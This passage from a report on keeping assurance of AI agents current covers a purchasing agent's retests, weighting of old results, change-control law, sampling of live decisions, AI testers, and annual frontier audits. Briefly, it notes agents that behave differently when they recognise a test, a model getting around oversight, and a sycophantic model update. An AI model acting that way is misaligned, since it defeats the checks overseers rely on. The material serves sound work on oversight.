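Shajari uses this distinction to decide what an agent may do. Valid and applicable evidence supports claims, and the organisation's policy turns those claims into permissions, up to a ceiling set by the person in charge. When evidence lapses, the agent's authority shrinks, even if nobody has found misbehaviour. In one of his examples, a trading agent that gets a new, less tested model may still analyse shares and recommend trades, but it can no longer place orders. Another trader with the same evidence might let the agent trade with simulated money, because the evidence doesn't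 determine how much risk people should accept. Britto proposes a similar arrangement for programming agents, which might keep the right to prepare a change but lose the right to merge it into the product.

Shajari tested his system in one setting, an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker. The person in charge had set a ceiling of $30,000 per order. In normal market conditions, the evidence and policy allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000. When the test switched to market conditions that the evidence didn't cover, the agent could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. It regained its earlier authority when normal conditions returned. Under a more tolerant policy, it could still place live orders of up to $5,000 after the same loss of evidence. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard, which no evidence depended on, didn't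 affect the agent's authority.

In another test, the agent's authority shrank after the system had authorised an order. The system rejected the order before it reached the broker, because each authorisation carried a number that became outdated when the authority changed. The purchasing company needs a similar check. If the agent approves an order on Monday evening and loses that power on Tuesday morning, the payment software should check the agent's authority again before sending the order.

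The 48 trading tests show that the prototype followed its own rules. Shajari developed the framework, the prototype and the scenarios himself, and in the tests the system was given what had changed and which evidence depended on it. The tests didn't measure whether the system would detect a change unaided, how it would handle a dependency that nobody had recorded, or whether it prevented any losses. Shajari also didn't compare the system with simpler arrangements, such as permissions that expire after a short time. His model doesn't cover agents that behave differently when they recognise a test, and he warns that an attacker could fake signs of trouble to keep an agent's authority low.

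The basic idea doesn't require his software. In June, the purchasing company could take back the agent's power to approve small exceptions until there is evidence about how the agent uses it. The agent would keep making recommendations, a person would decide, and the assurer would compare the agent's recommendations with the right decisions. At 300 small exceptions a week, 60 cases arrive in one working day, but it would be better to draw them from two or three weeks because a single day may not include some kinds of request.

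### Discounting an old result

Supplementing an old result with new tests still requires deciding how much the old result counts. One method is to give each old case a weight between 0 and 1, based on how relevant it still is. At a weight of 0.5 each, the 60 January cases count as 30.

Suppose that the assurer begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After 60 old passes with weight w and m new passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

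1 − 0.05^(1/(60w + m + 1))

| Weight of the January cases | Number of passes they count as | 95% upper bound | New passes needed for a bound below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4.8% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 9.2% | 28 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 17.1% | 43 |
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 58 |

At full weight, the bound is 4.8% rather than the 4.9% calculated earlier because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra pass. The table assumes that the cases are independent and that none of the new ones fails. If the January cases have half weight and one of the 28 new cases fails, the bound is about 7.8%.

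The weight is a judgement. No formula gives the right weight for old results after a provider updates the model, and two careful assurers might choose 0.3 and 0.7. The assurer should choose a weight and write down the reason before seeing the new results, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick one that brings the bound below 5%. Reporting the result for several weights also shows readers how much it depends on the choice. If the committee would reach the same decision at 0.25 and at 1, it doesn't need to agree on an exact weight.

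Giving old test results too much weight makes it easier to miss a deterioration. If the June control fails in 10% of cases, it would still pass 28 new cases in a row about once in 19 tries, but 58 in a row only about once in 450. An assurer who gives the January cases half weight and stops after 28 passes runs a much greater risk of accepting a bad control than one who requires 58.

Discounting also makes old failures count for less, which the assurer may not want. If the January test had found approvals missing, a later model update would be no reason to assume that the approvers had improved. The assurer can reasonably discount passes after a change while counting known failures in full until someone shows that the company has dealt with their cause.

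### A more cautious calculation

People often defend relying on old evidence by saying that the new system is better than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what such a belief can justify. Regulators already use similar ideas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simplified route to market for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and French railway law requires that a change leave safety "globally at least equivalent".

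Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p, and is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. The expected failure rate of the new system could then be as high as

1 − c(1 − p)

The assessor believes with probability c that the new system fails no more often than the old one. Otherwise it is worse, and the assessor cannot rule out that it fails every time. If the old system fails once in 1,000 uses and c is 90%, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is about 10%. Almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt about the new system, so even an excellent record for the old system does little to lower it.

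New tests improve this figure quickly, because even one pass rules out a system that fails every time. The table applies Littlewood and colleagues' method to a model update. It starts from the January result, which gave 95% confidence that the old failure rate was below 4.8%.

| Confidence that the June control is no worse | No new cases | 10 new passes | 60 new passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
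| 50% | 57% | 7.7% | 5.3% |

These are worst-case expected failure rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95% bounds in the previous table. With this method, no number of new passes can bring the figure below 4.8%, because the January result didn't show that the old control did better than that, and a new control that is "no worse" may be just as bad. With several hundred new passes, an assurer would get a lower figure by ignoring the January result and calculating a bound from the new cases alone.

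Littlewood and colleagues also describe a shortcut that looks cautious but is too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start with the same beliefs about its failure rate. But if the replacement has improved a terrible system into a mediocre one, it will take many more clean tests to rule out. In one of their examples, the old system's failure rate averages about one in 1,000. After 10,000 clean tests of the new system, the shortcut gives an expected rate of about 0.8 in 10,000, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is about 1.4 in 10,000.

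An assurer makes this error by giving the January cases full weight because the provider calls its new model an improvement. The cautious calculation is also limited, because Littlewood and colleagues assume that the new system does the same job in the same environment. It might suit a model update, but not the agent's power to approve small exceptions, because that control has no earlier version.

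### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

Two bodies of law already distinguish changes that need a new assessment from changes that an earlier assessment can cover. Both deal with software that changes after approval, though neither was written for purchasing agents.

In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, later changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

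- *Description of modifications:* the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- *Modification protocol:* how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results it must achieve.
- *Impact assessment:* the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

For example, the maker of software that reads chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner, and to release the new version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on independent images. The software has to keep its intended use, so the plan couldn't turn it into a tool for choosing treatments.

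The law also prevents devices from getting gradually worse through successive comparisons. If another company wants to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one with such a plan, it must compare its device with the version from before the planned changes. The purchasing company could adopt a similar rule and compare each new version with the January baseline as well as with the last version, which would reveal a gradual decline. If it compared each version only with the last one and accepted drops of up to one percentage point, five updates could take the agent from 98% to 93% without any of them being rejected.

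The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess whether a system conforms to the law before it goes on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, a change isn't substantial if the provider set it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

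These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. An agent that buys office supplies is probably not high-risk under the Act.

The two models differ mainly in who examines the plan. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, providers do the assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, so a vague plan may go unchallenged until something goes wrong. The FDA's arrangement is better for a company's own controls. The team that runs the purchasing agent could write the plan, and the assurer could approve it before the first change.

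### Whether anyone can plan an agent's changes

A company can plan some of its agent's changes quite precisely. For a move to a new version of the model, the purchasing company's plan might read:

- *Scope:* a new dated version from the same provider, with the same instructions, tools and permissions.
- *Tests:* 1,000 reference tasks, with a success rate no more than one percentage point below the January baseline, and 60 requests from invented unlisted suppliers, none of which the agent approves.
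- *Fallback:* people approve all exceptions until the new version passes, and the company returns to the old version if it fails.

Nobody can predict how a new language model will differ from the old one, so this plan specifies the tests the new model must pass rather than the changes to it. This makes the plan weaker than one for a device whose manufacturer knows what it will retrain and why, because a plan can include tests only for failures somebody has imagined. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, would have passed a plan made of OpenAI's standard evaluations.

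A plan also requires control over when a change takes effect. A medical manufacturer has this control because it decides when to release its software. A purchasing company controls the timing of only some changes, such as a move between dated model versions, and can't plan changes in connected agents or in the market.

An agent's memory falls in between. Shajari describes two decisions about an agent that learns: whether a learned change is fit to become active, and what authority the changed agent should then have. Until both are made, the change can stay in quarantine, where it can't affect real work. The purchasing company could do this by collecting new memories for a week, testing a copy of the agent that has them, and then adding them all to the working agent at once. This turns a continuous change into something like a software release, which the company can date, test and reverse.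 But the agent may repeat a mistake for up to a week after it could have learned to avoid it. Shajari hasn't tested the idea on an agent that learns.

No plan for model updates would have covered the agent's new power to approve small exceptions. That power changed the agent's purpose, and under both the FDA's plans and the AI Act's definition, a change of purpose is a reason for a fresh assessment.

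## How often to test again and how to state the result

The assurer's new tests in June will go out of date just as the January test did. To keep the evidence current, the company can test the purchasing agent at fixed intervals, retest it after each change, or check a sample of its live work every week.

| Approach | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Changes that happen between tests | Auditors and staff repeat the work even if nothing has changed |
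| Retest after a change | Changes that nobody reports or notices | The work grows with the number of changes, and someone has to look for them |
| Continuous assurance | Rare failures, and errors that reviewers don't recognise | People review decisions every week, and software has to collect the records |

### Choosing when to retest

Tests at fixed intervals are easy to plan, but a problem can persist until the next one. Suppose an update raises the purchasing agent's error rate to 5%, or 250 wrong decisions a week. If the company tests every 13 weeks and the update is equally likely to arrive at any time, the next test is 6.5 weeks away on average, and the agent makes about 1,600 wrong decisions before then. With a yearly test, the average wait is 26 weeks and the agent makes 6,500 wrong decisions. Both figures assume that the test always detects the problem.

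Shorter intervals mean more work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that a formal audit often lasts several weeks and takes up the audited staff's time. They suggest setting the interval by how quickly results go out of date. In their judgement, findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, findings about access controls and logging more slowly, and findings about who makes decisions slowest. On this reasoning, the purchasing company might review its approval policy once a year and the agent's decisions every quarter.

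Fixed dates also let people prepare for the tests. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year, partly to make them unpredictable. The purchasing company could still test every quarter but choose the week at random.

Retesting is most likely to be useful after an incident or a change, such as a new model version, a new permission or a shift in the kinds of request the agent receives. But if only these events trigger tests, an unnoticed fault in the provider's servers won't prompt one. Small changes can also add up. If staff reword one sentence of the agent's instructions each week, no single edit may seem to justify a test, so the company could require one after every tenth edit.

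Continuous assurance means gathering and judging evidence about controls the whole time a system is running. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that periodic audits can't keep up with agents because there are too few auditors to review each one. They propose borrowing a method from cybersecurity, where companies have moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring. In their version, software turns evidence from many tools into pass or fail results, then combines these into a status for each claim, each system and the whole organisation.

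A pass or fail result doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Six test cases with no failures and 600 with no failures both count as a pass, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 39% for six and 0.5% for 600. Combining results also raises the chance of including a wrong pass. If each of ten claims has an independent 5% chance of passing wrongly, there is a 40% chance that at least one has done so. Lupo and colleagues support their framework with its score on their own benchmark and a worked example using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Neither measures whether the framework finds problems sooner than periodic audits.

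The three approaches work best together because each misses different problems. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* combines two of them, with an independent audit at least once every 12 months and further assessments after significant changes or when new risks emerge. A weekly sample of live work would help detect changes that nobody reports.

### Frequent tests of the wrong configuration

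Suppose the purchasing company runs 60 simulated requests every night, and the agent passes them all for 100 nights. If the 6,000 cases are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.05%. But if the test copy of the agent still has the January model and no supplier database, that bound applies to an agent the company no longer uses.

According to Gulf News, faster testing helps only if the system has stayed the same. Before each run, the testing software can compare the live agent's configuration with the test copy's and store both with the result. If the configurations differ, the run shouldn't count as evidence about the live agent.

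Samples of live work avoid the problem of an outdated copy, but the assurer can still combine results from different configurations if the system changes during sampling. Suppose reviewers find no errors in 500 decisions over ten weeks, and the provider updated the model after the eighth week. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.6% for all 500 decisions, but only 100 of them came from the new model, and those 100 alone give a bound of 3%.

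### A weekly sample of 50 decisions

To monitor live work, the company could have people review 50 randomly chosen purchasing decisions each week and raise an alarm if they find three or more errors. If the agent's error rate is p and its errors are independent, the probability of an alarm in any given week is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ − 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ − 1,225p²(1 − p)⁴⁸

The three terms after the 1 are the probabilities of finding no errors, one error and two errors. The average wait for an alarm, in weeks, is 1 divided by the result.

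Suppose the company considers an error rate of 1% normal. At that rate, the probability of an alarm is 1.4% a week, so a false alarm comes about every 72 weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, the probability is 46% a week, and the alarm comes after 2.2 weeks on average. By then the agent has made about 540 wrong decisions, compared with about 110 at the normal rate.

A larger sample shortens the delay. The table compares three sample sizes, with the alarm threshold set so that false alarms come roughly once a year.

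| Weekly sample | Errors that raise an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Delay at a 5% error rate | Wrong decisions by then | Delay at a 2% error rate | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 72 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 540 | 12.8 weeks | 1,280 |
| 100 | 4 | 54 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 340 | 7.1 weeks | 710 |
| 200 | 6 | 62 weeks | 1.1 weeks | 270 | 4.7 weeks | 470 |

With all three sample sizes, a rise to 2% leads to more wrong decisions than a rise to 5% because it takes much longer to detect. Larger samples are most useful for detecting these smaller rises. For a rise to 5%, sampling 200 decisions instead of 100 makes little difference, since the company adds up the results only once a week.

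If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 50 decisions a week takes about eight hours and reviewing 200 takes about 33, which is nearly a full-time job. Whether the larger number is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. The company could also start with 50 a week and review 200 a week for a month after every known change, when a problem is most likely.

These figures depend on reviewers recognising every error in the sample. If they miss half the errors, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%. With a sample of 50 decisions, the average delay then rises from 2.2 weeks to 7.7, and the agent makes about 1,900 wrong decisions before the alarm.

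A weekly random sample will seldom include a rare, severe error such as the approval of a fraudulent supplier. So the company still needs separate tests for fraud, and one such approval should be enough to raise an alarm.

Weeks without an alarm also provide evidence. If reviewers find five errors in 500 decisions over ten weeks, the estimated error rate is 1% and the 95% upper bound is about 2.1%. The assurer can therefore use the sample to renew the conclusion as well as to detect problems, as long as the configuration did not change during those ten weeks.

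### What current schemes require

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, includes a principle called runtime assurance. It means that an agent's memory and actions continue to satisfy the properties checked before deployment, even as its inputs and surroundings change. Developers should validate new information before the agent stores it in long-term memory, and keep copies of the memory so they can restore an earlier state. Organisations that deploy agents should set the thresholds at which they will intervene.

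The principle also requires that monitoring for drift run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports. The principle doesn't specify a test interval, sample size or acceptable error rate. The Consensus is a statement of scientific priorities and emerging practice, so nobody has to follow it.

The Australian Government goes further and requires its own agencies to continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment. Suggested checks include whether the agent still pursues its set goals and stays within its permissions, whether its memory has become outdated, and whether its constraints or authorisations have changed. Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, their versions and any problems they have.

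The Australian guidance likewise leaves agencies to decide how many decisions to check and how many errors to accept. Several of the measures it suggests track technical performance, such as processor use and delays. An agent that quickly approves the wrong suppliers would score well on them, so an agency also needs people to judge a sample of the agent's decisions.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires outside experts to test an agent's use of tools at least every three months, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. The experts look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the standard covers risks such as leaked data, unsafe tool calls and failure to refer cases to people.

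The AIUC-1 certificate reflects only an annual audit, so Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly retest as well. A buyer also needs to know which version of the agent the retest covered. If the vendor changed the model the week after a retest, even a three-month-old result may describe a different agent from the one on sale.

### Using agents to test other agents

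People can't do all of this work by hand. The purchasing agent makes 5,000 decisions a week, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Fixed rules can check whether an order exceeds a limit, but not whether a supplier's excuse is convincing or whether a reworded instruction has changed the agent's task. Gulf News argues that agents can make these judgments soon enough for people to act on the results.

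Developers already use AI in this way. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, uses one agent to create realistic situations and test another agent in them. Language models then score the transcripts and pick out the most worrying ones for people to review. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI used Petri in a joint exercise, and that the UK's AI Security Institute used it in independent testing. An agent can try many more situations than a human team, including ones that develop over many steps.

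The tester may make the same mistakes as the agent it tests. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 5,000 decisions in a week, 250 of them wrong, and the tester misses 10% of ordinary errors. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, the tester finds 225 of the 250. But if 100 of the errors come from a form that both agents misread in the same way, the tester misses all 100, plus 15 of the other 150, and finds only 135. The company would then report an error rate of 2.7% when the true rate is 5%.

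Using a model from another provider may reduce this overlap but doesn't guarantee that the errors are unrelated. The company can measure the overlap by collecting errors people have found in the purchasing agent's real work and checking how many the tester catches. Errors invented for the test may be easier to recognise. If the tester catches 59 out of 59 independent errors, the upper bound on its miss rate is just under 5%, but only for the kinds of error people have already found.

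People should also recheck some of the decisions that the tester has passed. Suppose it passes 4,800 a week, and people recheck 50 of these and find nothing wrong. The upper bound on the share of passed decisions that are wrong is then 5.8%, so the tester could still have missed about 280 that week. After 12 such weeks, the bound falls to 0.5%, or about 24 a week. An update to either agent during that time would restart the count.

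Gomez and colleagues mention the worry that automated audit tools lead to an "infinite regress", since every tool that checks another needs checking too. The company can end the regress at the second step by having people check the tester. They would review 50 decisions a week instead of 5,000, and a named person would be responsible for the conclusion. The tester should be able to read the records it needs but not change them or the purchasing agent.

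Bengio and colleagues worry that this human check is becoming harder at the companies that build the most advanced models. These companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and their staff may struggle to verify that oversight. A purchasing decision is easier to check, because an experienced buyer can look up the supplier and the policy.

### Opinions as of a date and over a period

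An auditor's conclusion may concern a control on one date or throughout a period, and the two need different evidence. For an opinion as of a date, the PCAOB requires evidence that controls have worked for a sufficient time, which may be less than the year. If the company has replaced a control and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor does not have to test the old one for this opinion. But if the auditor relied on the old control earlier in the year, its past operation still matters.

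On 2 March, the purchasing company began letting its agent approve small exceptions. For a conclusion as of 30 June, the assurer needs evidence only about the new arrangement. For a conclusion about January to June, the assurer needs separate samples of the small exceptions that people approved before 2 March and those that the agent approved from then on. Pooling the two samples could hide a bad result in one of them.

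In general, testing a control over a longer period gives more evidence, and so does testing it closer to the date of the opinion. The PCAOB asks auditors to balance the two. Balancing them is harder when an agent's model changes every few months, because a long test period may cover several versions, while the latest version may have handled only a few weeks of work.

If an auditor tests a control in September for an opinion as of 31 December, the PCAOB requires the auditor to decide what further evidence is needed for the last three months. Auditors call this rolling the result forward. The decision depends on the control's risks and earlier results, how much evidence the auditor already has, the time remaining and the possibility of significant changes. When the risk is low, questioning staff may be enough. For an agent it rarely is, because staff may not know that the provider has updated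 its model.

Similar rules cover reports on outside service providers, which companies often receive months after the tests. Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor was tested from July to December and supplies the report, but the company needs a conclusion as of the following 30 June. The assurer asks what has changed since December. If doubts remain, the assurer could look at the company's own checks on the vendor, request specific information, ask for a new test or visit the vendor.

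The report's date is only one thing to check. A report that describes a vendor's controls without testing them is no evidence that they work. Some reports' conclusions also depend on the customer operating certain controls. If the vendor's agent was tested on the assumption that customers would limit its permissions, but a customer gives it access to everything, the clean result may not apply to that customer even on the day the report comes out. The PCAOB's rules don't cover AIUC-1 certificates, but a customer can ask the same questions about them.

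### Wording the conclusion

A report to the purchasing company's audit committee might include this entry: "AI purchasing controls are effective. Last tested: January. Status: green." The entry doesn't identify the controls, the version of the agent or the number of cases, and the committee couldn't tell from it that the agent can now approve exceptions itself. It also has no end date, so the status could stay green for years.

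A sound conclusion, based on a new sample with invented results, might read:

> Between 25 May and 12 June 2026, the purchasing agent approved 900 small exceptions without human review. The assurer drew 60 of these at random, and two experienced buyers checked them against company policy and the payment records and found no wrong approvals. With 95% confidence, the agent wrongly approved no more than 4.9% of the 900, or about 44, which is within the company's limit of 5%. The result applies to configuration 14, which includes the model version dated 20 April and the supplier database. It does not cover large exceptions, or exceptions that the agent treated as routine. On 16 June, the company switched off the database's function for accepting quotations, which none of the 60 approvals had used. A comparison of configuration records on 22 June found no other changes, and the provider has announced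 none. The conclusion holds until 30 September 2026, unless before then the company or the provider changes the model, the company changes the agent's instructions, tools or permissions, small exceptions exceed 450 a week, or the weekly sample raises an alarm.

The upper bound keeps readers from taking "no wrong approvals" in the test to mean that the agent made none at all. Under a related PCAOB rule, auditors should not report that they noted no deficiencies below the most serious kind, because their audit isn't designed to find all of them. The company's 5% limit also matters because a bound can't show that a control is good enough until someone has decided what error rate is tolerable.

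"Found no other changes" is more accurate than "nothing else has changed", and readers can also see from the sentence how and when the assurer looked. Auditors of US-listed companies must get a written statement from management about any changes after the date of the opinion that might significantly affect the company's controls. The purchasing company's assurer could ask the team that runs the agent for a similar statement, but should still compare the configuration records, because the team may not know about every change.

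The date of 30 September is a precaution against undetected changes. It can't be derived exactly from the test result. A company that reviews a large weekly sample could reasonably choose a later date than one that does no monitoring.

If every minor edit ends a conclusion with this many conditions, it may nearly always have lapsed by the time anyone needs it. The assurer can reduce this risk by choosing only events that affect the assumptions behind the result as grounds for ending the conclusion, and by allowing someone to confirm in writing that a particular change makes no difference. The company should also decide in advance what happens when a conclusion ends. For example, people might approve all small exceptions until there is a new conclusion.

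The committee doesn't need the full text every month. A dashboard could show "within limit, 25 May to 12 June, configuration 14" and turn grey when the live configuration no longer matches. Grey would mean that nobody currently knows whether the control works, not that it has failed. Gulf News warns that a green status encourages everyone to move on, and an automatic change to grey would at least interrupt that.

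### Annual audits of AI developers

Some lawmakers have set a fixed interval for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) passed both houses on 29 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first US law to require large frontier developers to have annual compliance audits by independent outsiders. The audit requirement starts in 2028.

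The Illinois law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the bill's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, the framework must cover how the developer responds to safety incidents and manages risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

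An annual audit can support a current conclusion about matters that change slowly. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly reviews the professional baseline and best suited to governance and stable technical controls. If an auditor finds that a developer followed its assessment procedure for every new model during the year, there is some reason to expect the developer to follow it for the next one. The Illinois law also requires reports before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and reports of critical safety incidents. Readers could learn about important changes between audits from these reports.

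One argument against relying on annual audits is that both models and organisations can change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days, so a developer might release three models between audits. They also note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and new teams may not follow the procedures that the auditor saw working.

A company can also have good procedures and still fail technically. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it failed to fix known weaknesses that attackers then used. Reports between audits may not reveal such failures, because under the Illinois bill the developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial enough to require new disclosures. A developer that sets a high threshold could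 make many changes without reporting them.

An annual audit can therefore show whether a developer has been following its safety framework, and someone can extend that finding to a later date by asking what has changed since the audit. But the audit can't show that the safeguards work on a model released afterward. That requires tests of the new model and its safeguards, which the developer would have to run long before the next annual audit.

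Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up internal audit teams that report to the board, not to the people who build or release the models. An employee would lead the team and bring in outside specialists when needed. This would keep sensitive information inside the company and make the findings more credible than purely internal ones. The team could review governance every year, audit the riskiest areas more often after an incident, and continuously monitor access controls and logs.

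Internal auditors could also carry out rapid reviews when something unexpected happens, but these take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. If models come out every 110 days, a model would be between a third and a half of the way to being replaced by the time its review finished, so the developer would still need automatic monitoring to find urgent problems.
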